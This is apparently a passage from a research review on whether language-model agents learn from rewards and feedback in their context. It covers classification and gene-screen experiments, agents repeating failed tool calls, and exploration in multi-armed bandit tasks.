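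Showing the model attempts at a different task halved its score on MBPP+. In ScienceWorld, such attempts led to about the same score as the agent's own rewarded history, so the evidence that attempts must come from the same task is mainly from programming. The comparison also lacks a run with no history, so it is hard to say whether scrambled attempts help the model or unrelated ones harm it, perhaps because it copies from them.

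### Classification with 77 possible answers

Monea and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about rewards. In Banking77, one of their five classification tasks, the model reads a message from a bank customer and assigns it to one of 77 categories. It then sees whether its answer was correct, but never sees the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B began at 6.2% accuracy and reached 72.2% after about 10,000 messages. When Monea and colleagues removed or inverted the feedback, accuracy hardly rose above its starting level.

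In the most effective set-ups, the harness kept only the model's correct answers. In the set-up that reached 72.2%, the harness also gave each correct answer a one-in-ten chance of appearing in any given prompt, which varied the prompts and so encouraged the model to try different answers. When the harness kept every answer and recorded whether it was correct, the models didn't learn effectively.

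This filter changes the examples as well as the rewards. At 6.2% accuracy, 1,000 messages yield about 62 correct answers and 938 wrong ones. With the filter, the model reads only the 62 or so correct examples, which is close to ordinary in-context learning. Without rewards, the harness can't filter, so the model reads the wrong answers too. The collapse in accuracy therefore shows that the agent as a whole needs the rewards, but it may be the harness that uses them, not the model.

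One of the variations does suggest that the models responded to the verdicts themselves. When the random selection included both right and wrong answers with true verdicts, the models still learned, though less well. They also learned when 10% of the verdicts were false, but they barely improved when all the verdicts were inverted or removed. The agents built their own histories, so their recorded answers may also have differed between these conditions, but the verdicts probably explain at least part of the difference in learning.

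Monea and colleagues then replaced the category names with meaningless ones such as "label5", so that the models could no longer use their training to match a message to its label. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 27.6% on CLINC150, a task with 150 categories. Without rewards, the models didn't improve on these labels. This is fairly strong evidence that an agent can learn something new from rewards alone, as long as its harness discards the failures.

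### Scores without a right answer in view

*Reward Is Enough* found that performance improved on tasks with more open answers. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts when its prompt contained its earlier attempts and their scores, compared with 49% when it made 50 independent attempts. A separately prompted GPT-4.1 scored the attempts by rating, after each step, how likely the remaining numbers were to make 24.

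This gap reflects the scores, the history, and the prompt's instructions to alternate between trying something new and building on the model's best attempts. The version with every reward set to zero did worse, but the paper's ablation study didn't include flipped or shuffled scores, so it can't show whether the model used the differences between scores.

Stronger evidence comes from a test that used abstracts of scientific papers published after the model's training. The model wrote an abstract, received a score for how much of the real abstract's wording it had reproduced, and tried again. Its scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while those from independent sampling and written self-reflection levelled off early. The model couldn't have memorised these abstracts, so its scores were an important source of information about their wording. Longer abstracts also tend to reproduce more of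 the wording, so the model may partly have learned to write longer abstracts, which would still be a very simple kind of learning from rewards.

*Reward Is Enough* also examined 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B. Attention heads control how much the model draws on each part of its context. In 29% of them, attention to a past response was significantly correlated with its reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The correlation alone doesn't show that the heads responded to the recorded reward, because highly rewarded responses probably also differed in their text and tend to be more recent in an improving run.

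### The dispute over gene experiments

To find out which genes affect some property of a cell, such as how much of an immune protein it makes, biologists can switch genes off one at a time. Testing all 18,000 or more is expensive, so they may test a batch and use the results to choose the next. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gave this choice to a language model with the earlier results in its prompt. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent was on average 21% better at predicting relevant genes than conventional statistical methods trained for the task.

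Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether the agent used those results at all. They paired each tested gene with the outcome of another gene, which preserved the overall spread of outcomes but made them useless for choosing the next genes. The table shows how many hits (genes with the desired effect) Claude 3.5 Sonnet found in five rounds of 128 genes, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the number of hits expected from choosing at random among 18,000 genes.

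| Dataset | True outcomes | Scrambled outcomes | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 33 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 34 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 33 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 33 |

Overall, the agent did no better with true outcomes than with scrambled ones, so its advantage over random choice on IL2 and IFNG must have come mostly from what it already knew about genes. But the outcomes did contain useful information. Linear UCB, a relative of UCB1 that generalises between similar options, found 93 hits on IL2 using Qwen-2-7B's numerical representations of the genes. The agent found 33 when the same model made the choices.

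Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) set out to answer such negative findings in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* Their agents searched for genes that alter the appearance of cells in Cell Painting, a method that stains the parts of a cell and measures them in microscope images. Across 800 independently replicated experiments, agents with feedback made 53.4% more discoveries on average than agents that relied on their training alone. The gain disappeared when the researchers scrambled the outcomes, a difference of 13 hits. The earlier study used essentially the same control and got the opposite result.

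Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, revisited the dispute with 20 gene screens and ten rounds of 100 genes. They left out the outcomes instead of scrambling them, but kept the list of genes already tested. Every language model tested this way did slightly worse without the outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as expected from random choice with the outcomes and 4.38 times as many without them. For GLM-5.1, an open model, the figures were 4.00 and 3.65.

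The models also did not use much of the information in the outcomes. Edwards and colleagues trained a small network on 1,349 earlier screens to choose genes from past results. When it took over from Gemini after three rounds, the combination found 5.67 times as many hits as random choice, more than either found alone. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) detected no benefit from giving a language model repeated feedback rather than asking it for a single recommendation. The difference in how well the two approaches ranked candidates was −0.011 on a transformed correlation scale, with a 95% interval from −0.028 to +0.007, which doesn't rule out a small benefit.

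### Why the results differ

Rewards can't add much when a model already does well without them. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models played students with a particular misconception and received feedback on either that misconception or a different one. Models that could solve the problem unaided changed their answers at similarly high rates in both cases.

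The gene studies partly fit this pattern, as a comparison of their baselines shows.

| Study | Hits without true feedback, relative to random choice | Change with true feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.7 times | −2% |
| Wainrib and colleagues | about 1.7 to 1.9 times | +53% |
| Edwards and colleagues, GLM-5.1 | 3.65 times | +10% |
| Edwards and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.38 times | +8% |

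The baseline for Wainrib and colleagues is an estimate. Owkin, the company behind the study, reports in *Towards AI scientists that learn from the lab* that agents with feedback found 166% to 185% more genes than random selection. Dividing out the 53.4% gain gives the baseline, if both figures describe the same runs. On these numbers, feedback added much more for Wainrib and colleagues than for Edwards and colleagues, whose models already had enough prior knowledge to do far better than chance. But the agent that Gupta and colleagues tested started about as close to chance as Wainrib and colleagues' agents and gained nothing, so the strength of the prior can't fully explain the difference.

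The choice of model probably matters too. Wainrib and colleagues found that feedback added 11 hits with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 0.8 with Sonnet 4.5, a gain that wasn't significant. Gupta and colleagues used an even older model. Wainrib and colleagues infer that learning from experimental feedback requires a certain level of capability. However, about 33% to 45% of the genes that Sonnet 4.5 proposed didn't exist, compared with 3% to 9% for Sonnet 4.6. An agent can't test a gene that doesn't exist, so Sonnet 4.5 may have understood the feedback but been unable to act on it.

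Small model size can't be the main reason Kwon and colleagues found weak effects, although they tested no model known to exceed 100 billion parameters. In Monea and colleagues' experiments, every Qwen2.5 model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters improved substantially, with larger ones generally reaching higher accuracy. The studies differed much more in how much a model could learn from each reward. If a model has no idea which of 77 categories is right, being told "correct" gives it log₂ 77, or 6.3 bits, of information, while being told "incorrect" rules out one category and gives it log₂(77/76), or 0.02 bits. It makes sense, then, that Monea and colleagues' agents learned mostly from their successes. In a programming problem, a score of 0.6 may add little, because it doesn't identify the fault and a capable model can often find the fault by reading the program.

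When feedback is the main source of an answer, agents rely on it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared tool-using agents that received accurate evidence, misleading evidence or none, and found that they could do worse with misleading evidence than with none, which wouldn't happen if they ignored it. But this evidence was text relevant to the question, which is easier to use than a number that rates an earlier attempt.

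Rewards can also help through the harness, as they did in Banking77. In the programming tasks, Kwon and colleagues' model did better when the harness showed it the highest-scoring attempts rather than the lowest-scoring ones. So an agent can benefit from its rewards even if the model hardly responds to the reward numbers in its context.

The format of a reward in the prompt may hide some of its effect. In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with four verdicts that ranged from "failure" to "success". Flipped rewards then led to worse scores than true ones, a difference that hadn't appeared with numbers. Having the model write a short thought before the program also seemed to help. The share of outputs that reproduced the best attempt rose from 3.0% to 5.7%, and the share that reproduced the worst fell from 2.5% to 1.3%. But Δ for the worst attempt rose from 0.360 to 0.434,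 so the two measures conflict on whether the model had become better at avoiding bad attempts.

More reasoning can also make a model depend less on feedback. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, a reasoning version of Qwen3-80B changed its answers more often than the standard version but distinguished less between relevant and irrelevant feedback, presumably because it could work out the answer without the feedback.

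Kwon and colleagues leave open what happens when rewards favour something the model would otherwise avoid. In their programming tasks, the highest reward goes to a correct program, which the model would aim to write anyway, so a model that followed its rewards would often produce the same program as one that ignored them.

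## Why do agents repeat actions they have just seen fail?

An error message is usually clearer feedback than a score, but an agent may still repeat the command that produced it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) classifies 31 failed runs by an agent built on an early version of GPT-4. More than a third failed because the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. The paper reports only two such cases in 32 failed runs by o1, a later reasoning model.

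The weaker agent may not have understood the error, but the harness also puts the failed command back in front of the model, and models tend to copy what they read. Kwon and colleagues' model copied its earlier attempts only slightly less often when they marked every attempt as a failure or told it to try a different direction.

### How copying can outweigh an error message

Suppose an agent looks up a colleague with `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, but the tool's argument is called `name`. The tool returns an error, and the harness appends the call and the error to the context. The correct call also begins with `find_contact(`, so after writing that much, the model still has to choose between `name` and `contact_name`. Language models contain induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever came next more likely.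 Here they find the failed call and make `contact_name` more likely. The error message should have the opposite effect, if the model uses it.

*Feedback That Backfires*, by Esmail Gumaan, measures the combined effect as the corrective gain,

G = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

where C is the context before the attempt, a is the failed action and o is the error message. If G is positive, recording the failure made the action less likely. If G is negative, it made the action more likely.

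Gumaan separated the effect of copying from the effect of the error's meaning by replacing the error with a neutral message, "Call recorded." The copying term is the change in log-probability when the harness adds the call with the neutral message. The meaning term is the further change when the error replaces that message. The two terms add up to −G, the total change when the harness adds the call with its error.

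The table applies this to the call above, using the average results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters. The table also includes a false message that the call succeeded.

| What the context contains | Log-probability of the failed call, compared with no attempt |
|---|---|
| The call and "Call recorded." | +9.9 |
| The call and a success message | +11.0 |
| The call and the error message | +13.9 |

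The model was more likely to repeat the call after an error than after a success. The copying term is 9.9, the meaning term is 4.0, and G is −13.9. Three of the six models Gumaan tested showed this pattern clearly, and one showed the reverse.

The meaning term could be positive even in a model that understands the error message. After a success, the agent should go on to the next step, but after an error it still has to look up the contact, and the call it needs closely resembles the one that failed. "Call recorded." may also suggest that the step is finished.

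### Results for six small models

Recording the failure made the failed call more likely in all six models, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For tool calls, the log-probability of the failed call rose by an average of 17.4 nats, or 1.03 per token, so each token became about 2.8 times as likely on average. Copying accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4 nats, or 83%.

Gumaan also compared the probability the models gave the failed call with the probabilities of the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the total for these four calls rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. With greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items, up from 0% before the attempt. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated the call on 27% to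 43% of items. Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated it on 3%, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its text with the failed one. But its log-probability rose by only 4.3, about 13 less than the failed call's did.

The wording of the error made almost no difference to how likely the agent was to repeat the failed call. A longer message that named the right argument changed the call's log-probability by −0.2, with a 95% interval that included zero. Quoting the failed call in the message, as Python's error reports often do, raised it by 0.7. A second identical failure raised it by 3.3.

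In a second test, the models read short Python programs with one deliberate bug, followed by the interpreter's real output. G was again about −1 per token, averaged over three models. This time the error message made the failed program slightly less likely, but the tendency to copy it was far stronger. The change of sign fits the explanation above, because these tasks ask for a single program and have no next step.

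Copying was weaker in larger models. In the SmolLM2 family, the copying term fell from 21.7 at 135 million parameters to 11.7 at 1.7 billion, while the meaning term stayed between 2.2 and 2.5. A line fitted through all six models reaches G = 0 at about 38 billion parameters. When Gumaan left out one model at a time, this estimate ranged from 20 to 79 billion, so we can't use the line to determine the size at which the effect would disappear, if it does.

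### Four remedies

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions in 24 simulated office tasks, with up to six actions per task and greedy decoding. The harness handled failures in six ways.

| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
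| Keeps both and adds a "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps both and bans the failed call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Uses the description and the ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deletes the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The description gives the tool's name and the type of error without quoting the call. In the earlier probability test, it removed 76% of the increase in the failed call's log-probability. A note saying only that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, which suggests the benefit came from leaving out the call. In the running agent, repeats fell from 31% to 16%, but the 95% interval for the change was −32 to +2 percentage points, so the improvement might be due to chance.

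The ban works during decoding. If the model has written all of a failed call except its last token, the harness blocks that token. The model can still begin the same way and end differently, which it needs to do when the correct call has the same opening. The ban reduced repeats more reliably, by 10 to 38 points. In one run, however, the agent kept its failed `write_file` call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, which counts as a new call but didn't correct the mistake.

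The "do not repeat" instruction had no detectable effect on repetition in either experiment, but it was the only remedy that increased the number of solved tasks, from 10 to 14 of the 24. Gumaan doesn't explain why, and with so few tasks and several remedies to compare, the gain may be due to chance. With the remedies that did reduce repetition, the model solved no more tasks than with the standard harness. One reason is that 18% of this model's actions were prose where the task needed a tool call, and none of the remedies fixes that.

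Deleting the failed attempt leaves the model nothing to copy, but it also restores the exact context that led to the failure. With greedy decoding, the same context produces the same action. An agent that makes its first mistake on the second of six actions will therefore make it five times, and four of those five failures are repeats, which gives the 80% rate in the table. This result applies only to agents with little or no randomness, because with random sampling a fresh attempt could turn out differently.

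### Planted mistakes and the agent's own

The deletion result also complicates the main finding. The agent repeated itself in 80% of failures when the harness deleted the attempt, but in only 31% when the harness kept the call and the error. Recording the failure therefore made repetition much less common in the running agent, even though it made the failed call more likely in the probability test.

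The difference probably comes from how the failed calls were produced. For the probability test, Gumaan made them by altering correct calls, so that every model was tested on the same ones. Under greedy decoding, none of the models would have written any of these calls beforehand. The calls therefore started with low probabilities, which had far more room to rise than to fall. In the running agent, each failed call was by definition the model's first choice, and almost any change to the context might lead it to choose something else.

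*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) offers some support for this. Its agent had to open a mechanical puzzle by moving joints, and it fell into fewer loops when its observations were noisier. Noise changes the context from one attempt to the next without giving the agent useful information about the puzzle.

It is therefore uncertain how much copying contributes to agents repeating their own mistakes. The most direct evidence is the drop from 31% to 16% when the harness describes the call instead of quoting it, but that drop wasn't statistically significant. The model can also make the same call again without copying, since the task and tool descriptions that first led to it are still in the context. This would explain why the ban still blocked some repeats when the harness used only descriptions.

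Gumaan ran the study alone on a laptop, using six very small models in the probability test and only one in the running agent. The results may not hold for the much larger models behind most commercial agents.

### Larger models

None of the studies of larger models below measured corrective gain, but *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh et al., 2026) ran a closely related test on Qwen3-8B. The agent solved coding puzzles through a series of tool calls. At 300 points in these runs, the study sampled the agent's next action with and without the record of its latest call. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when it could see the record and in 48.8% when it couldn't. These calls had returned a result instead of an error, so the agent had less reason to try them again than it would after a failure.

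Chen and colleagues then looked at 150 points where the agent had made a call even though it already had the result, and varied what the agent could read about that call.

| What the context contains | Samples that make the call |
|---|---|
| The history before the call first ran | 73.7% |
| The same, with a note that the agent proposed the call but didn't run it | 73.9% |
| The same, with a note that also gives the result | 29.0% |
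| The full history, including the call and its result | 16.5% |
| The full history without that record | 53.3% |

Mentioning the call without its result had no detectable effect on repetition, so there was little sign of copying. However, the starting rate of 74% left less room for an increase than in Gumaan's test. Adding the result reduced repetition sharply. Repetition also depended on what another call might achieve. At 80 other points, where the same call had earlier returned something different, the model made the call again in 51.7% of samples even with the full record. These results are good evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model uses the outcomes in its context.

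Agents don't reliably use the results already in their context. In 29.0% of tasks, Qwen3-8B made at least one call that returned a result it already had, even with its full history in view. The rate was 33.3% for Qwen3-14B and 26.0% for Qwen3-32B, so size made little difference in this range. When the harness summarised older history to save space, the 8B model's rate rose to 57.3%.

Warnings didn't change the model's behaviour much. Chen and colleagues tried a harness that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning, but the model still proposed repeats in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the harness. They had much more success training the model to prefer the action that had eventually got it out of a loop over the one that had kept it there, which cut the share of tasks with loops from 57.3% to 6.1%. After this training, the 8B model solved hardly any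 more tasks, but the 14B and 32B models each solved about 7 percentage points more.

Reasoning before acting may matter more than model size. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the scoring didn't penalise them for starting from a wrong total. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. The models received no error messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback can overcome the influence of a flawed record.

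Even strong models can get stuck on hard tasks. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), models try to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3 Pro went into loops in 13% of the easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those cases. On the hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best recovery rate, at 12%. On these tasks, a model may return to the same pages because it cannot find a better route, rather than because it ignores the result or copies an earlier move.

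Counts of repeated actions can't distinguish between these causes. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model made the same call at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of its samples, and interpreted this as a failure to process feedback. But its example is the command "HEAD NORTH", which could be three separate moves if the agent was in a text game. Repetition also doesn't always lead to failure. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) found that an agent took the same action in the same state at least three times in 44 of 134 simulated household tasks, but still completed 14 of those 44.

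### When more feedback lowers scores

If old actions in the context can mislead a model, adding feedback might make an agent worse at a task it can already do. *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (Yang, Leitner and Burke, 2025) reported this in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent sees the whole grid in its prompt and turns left, turns right or moves forward until it reaches a goal. The paper started with a prompt that described the task and asked for step-by-step reasoning, then added one kind of feedback at a time. The table shows how many of 100 episodes ended at the goal within 100 steps, for Llama 3.1 8B and then Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

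| Prompt | 5×5 grid | 16×16 grid | 9×9 grid with a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and reasoning instructions | 98 / 92 | 94 / 97 | 36 / 35 |
| + last action and its effect | 96 / 0 | 64 / 82 | 22 / 0 |
| + reward for that action | 93 / 63 | 63 / 89 | 18 / 0 |
| + total reward and steps so far | 95 / 61 | 79 / 99 | 30 / 10 |
| + the model's summary of its own strategy | 33 / 88 | 0 / 69 | 0 / 20 |

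On the three grids, an agent that moved at random reached the goal in 44, 11 and 6 episodes, so Llama with the full prompt did worse than chance on all of them. A conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained separately on each grid, always succeeded.

Telling the agent its last action caused some of the largest drops in score. Llama's score on the large grid fell from 94 to 64, a drop of more than five standard errors. The agents may have copied the action they were told about. An agent that reads that it just turned left, and keeps turning left, will spin on the spot. However, Yang and colleagues don't report which actions the agents took, and a score of exactly 0 could also mean that the model stopped answering in the required format.

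The results show very little about learning from rewards, because an agent in these grids earns a reward only when it reaches the goal, which ends the episode. Every reward it reads before then is 0. Adding the reward for the last action barely changed Llama's scores. The scores partly recovered after the running total of rewards and a count of steps were added together.

The strategy summary is text the model wrote itself. Adding it to the basic prompt, with no other feedback, lowered Llama's score from 98 to 0 on both open grids, so environment feedback didn't cause Llama's collapse in the last row. Qwen's score on the small grid only rose from 80 to 81.

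## Do agents try enough alternatives to find out what pays, and can training change that?

An agent that never tries the better action gets no evidence that it is better, however well it responds to the results it sees. Researchers usually study this problem with multi-armed bandits, where an agent that wants to do well has to risk a lower reward now to find out whether another arm is better.

The cost of choosing badly is the regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. If each arm a pays 1 with probability μ(a) and 0 otherwise, the regret after T choices is

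R(T) = T μ* − E[ μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T) ]

where μ* is the best arm's probability of paying.

### A learner that gives up too early

Suppose arm A gives a reward with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.5. An agent tries each arm once and from then on chooses the one with the higher average. In 40% of runs A gives no reward on its first try, and in half of those B gives one. In these runs, 20% of the total, A's average is 0 and B's stays above 0 however often B fails later, so the agent never tries A again. Over 100 choices it picks B 99 times, for a regret of 99 × 0.1 = 9.9.

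In another 20% of runs, both arms fail at first. If the agent then picks at random until one arm gives a reward, it stays with that arm permanently, and in 45% of these cases that arm is B, the worse one. In total, the agent gets stuck on the worse arm in at least 29% of runs.

This strategy is called greedy. Every choice the agent makes follows from its rewards, and swapping the first two results would have made it choose A instead. But its later choices alone would look like a fixed preference for B, just as the invoice agent's choices looked like a fixed preference for `search`.

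Good bandit algorithms keep some chance of returning to an arm that failed early. UCB1 adds a larger bonus to the scores of arms it has tried less often. If A fails on its only try and B pays on two of its first three, A scores 1.67 and B scores 1.63, so the algorithm returns to A on the fifth choice. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. If all payoff rates were equally likely at the start, then after one failure for A and one success for B, there is still a one-in-six chance that A is better, so Thompson sampling picks A with that probability.

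### GPT-4 and the five buttons

The best-known test of exploration in language models is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from 2023. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.4, and the model usually chose 100 times.

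The researchers varied the prompt in five ways. It described either buttons or advertisements, and either hinted at the need to explore or did not. It gave the history as a raw list or as a summary with the average payoff of each arm. It asked for one arm or for a probability for each arm, and it allowed written reasoning or only an answer. This makes 32 possible designs, but the researchers tried only about ten on GPT-4 because of the cost.

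Total reward is a poor measure in such short runs, since luck can hide a bad strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted suffix failures, which are runs where the agent never picks the best arm after a certain point, which they set at halfway. An agent that has stopped trying the best arm can't discover its mistake, so a longer run is unlikely to help. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to improve exploration without training, uses the same measure.

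| Learner, 100 choices | Runs with a suffix failure | Choices of the arm with the best average so far | Median reward (0 = always a worse arm, 1 = always the best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 76% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, history summarised | 60% | 99% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, summary, hint and reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0.47 |

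The two versions of GPT-4 that failed did so for different reasons. With the summary, the model almost always chose the arm with the best average so far, so it used its feedback but got stuck like the agent in the example. With the basic prompt, it chose that arm only about half the time, so some of its failures must have come from misreading the record or from something other than the rewards.

An average score can mislead. GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB because in many runs it found the best button early and kept pressing it, but in the other runs it hardly ever pressed that button. In a longer test of 500 choices, more than 60% of 20 runs ended in a suffix failure, and the model earned much less reward than the bandit algorithms.

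The only design that avoided every kind of failure combined the hint, the summary and written reasoning, and repeated the instruction to reason at the end of the prompt. Without that repetition, three runs in ten had suffix failures. Two of the designs that asked for probabilities also had no suffix failures, but the model kept spreading its choices almost evenly over the buttons.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that an external summary is important, which would be a problem for complex tasks where no short summary exists. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that most prompts failed. In a larger test with 200 choices, the successful design had suffix failures in five of 40 runs with the raw list and one of 40 with the summary, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors.

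The study also tested single choices made from fixed records of earlier choices and rewards. With one prompt, GPT-3.5 picked the arm with the best average in 50% of cases when the records came from random choices and in 84% when they came from UCB. UCB's own rate ranged from 55% to 84%, depending on the source of the records. A single choice from a fixed record can show whether a model reacts to rewards, but it's a poor guide to whether the model explores enough.

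### What newer models do better

The tasks GPT-4 failed required two skills, reading the record and deciding when to look further. Harris and Slivkins tested the first by giving models complete records, with the same number of tries for each of five arms, and asking which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often answered incorrectly and did worse with longer records. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, was right every time. These results suggest that some of the earlier failures had little to do with exploration, and that newer models have largely overcome them in simple problems.

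Models still had trouble with harder records. In one version, the payoff of each button depended on numbers shown on a screen, so an average for each button was no longer enough. GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but none beat a linear regression, which had an advantage because the payoffs were linear. In a text version with nonlinear payoffs, the regression picked the best action about 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 still did worse.

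To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked models to suggest a few promising options from a huge set, then let the bandit algorithm UCB1 choose among them. With ten films out of 1,682, UCB1 earned about 672 points over 1,000 recommendations when Qwen-2.5 picked the films, 735 when Mistral-7B did, and 570 when the films were random. The models made their suggestions before seeing any payoffs, so the result shows the value of a behavioural prior but leaves open whether a model would try a film again after it had disappointed one viewer.

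Austin and colleagues did let models play a whole bandit task themselves in their study of misleading arm names. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB1, but this is only weak evidence that it explored. Its prompt included a summary of average payoffs, much like GPT-4's successful prompt. The payoffs also never varied, so even the greedy agent in the example above would have succeeded.

Even in this easy version, OLMo-3.1 32B did little better than chance in the farm and clothing framings. It clearly beat chance only when the prompt said that the task was a bandit problem, so the model could evidently explore more than it did by default.

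Gemini had difficulty in one condition of the clothing version, in which the prompt described a user's tastes and climate and the item names suggested which would suit. Its normalised regret was 0.07 when the names suggested the item with the highest reward, but 0.56, slightly worse than chance, when they suggested the item with the lowest. Austin and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on its priors as tasks become more complex. They ran each condition only ten times, so this needs a larger test.

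They also tried to correct the models with instructions. A warning that names might be misleading made models try slightly more arms. When the prompt also said "Make sure to explore", they tried many more. This usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were accurate, because exploring is wasteful when the first guess is right.

Results from a small model such as Flash Lite may understate what the strongest 2026 models can do. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, explored well enough to succeed in every run on Park and colleagues' symbol maps. But what an agent finds in a map cell doesn't depend on chance, so the maps don't test whether it will retry an option that has already given a bad result, as it must in a noisy bandit.

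### Greedy models and copying models

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) investigated why Google's Gemma 2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) explore poorly. Each agent chose 50 times among 5, 10 or 20 buttons. With ten buttons and written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger models tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. They tried most of these buttons in the first ten choices, then kept to the ones that had given high rewards.

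With 20 buttons, even the largest models left 55% untried. This is the most extreme case Schmied and colleagues report, but leaving so many buttons untried may not have been a mistake. Trying every button once takes 20 of the 50 choices, which leaves little time to profit from the best one, and the two larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 choices. Schmied and colleagues also say that 50 choices are too few for 20 buttons. The result with ten buttons is better evidence that the models explore too little.

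The researchers tested for copying by building histories from random choices and then repeating the last action up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action in 96% of cases, regardless of its reward, and became more certain of it as the repetitions increased. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action in only 14% of cases and became less certain of it with more repetitions. It was mostly greedy, choosing the action with the best rewards so far. In this family, the smallest model persisted with an action largely because it was copying, while the largest did so because of the rewards it had seen.

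Schmied and colleagues also tested whether the largest model could act on a good strategy it had worked out itself. They asked it to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of each button and act on the result. The paper reports that 87% of the calculations identified the right button, but the figures in its breakdown add up to 90%. The table shows what the model did after a correct calculation.

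| Action after a correct calculation | Share |
|---|---|
| The button with the highest UCB value | 24% |
| The best button among those already tried | 64% |
| Another button | 12% |

The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. Under their definitions, the first two rows would describe the same action if the model had already tried the highest-value button. The 64% must therefore be cases where the calculation favoured an untried button but the model pressed one it had already tried. The model's reasoning in the context did not reliably determine its next action.

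This complicates the finding that written reasoning brings models closer to Bayes' rule. Better beliefs help only if the agent acts on them, and this model strongly tended to choose actions that had already been rewarded. The model was also fairly small and lacked the long reasoning training of later models, so the gap between beliefs and actions may be narrower today.

### What fine-tuning improved

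Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning on their written reasoning as well as their choices. Regret fell for both models on bandits they had not seen in training. The share of buttons the smaller model tried was lower after the first 10,000 updates, but after 30,000 it was about 12 percentage points higher than before training.

Copying also decreased, but only partly. When the history contained up to ten repetitions of an action, the smaller model's rate of choosing the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%. With many repetitions, the rate remained high.

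Ordinary rewards gave the model only a weak reason to explore. When the researchers added a bonus of 1 during training each time the model tried a new button, it tried about 70% of the buttons instead of 50%, and its regret fell further. Supervised training on 32,000 runs of UCB worked even better, bringing the same small model's regret to about the level of UCB's. A model of that size could therefore represent a good strategy, so the obstacle was apparently the habits it had acquired.

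Having the agent try every button once before choosing freely greatly improved performance at all three model sizes, without any training. The models could choose well once the record covered all the options, which matches what Harris and Slivkins found for simple records.

Fine-tuning also helped in noughts and crosses. Against a random opponent, the small model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. Against a strong search algorithm, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing. The researchers trained the model separately for this game, so the result doesn't show that exploration learned on bandits carries over to other tasks, a question they leave to future work.

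### Teaching a model to learn from its context

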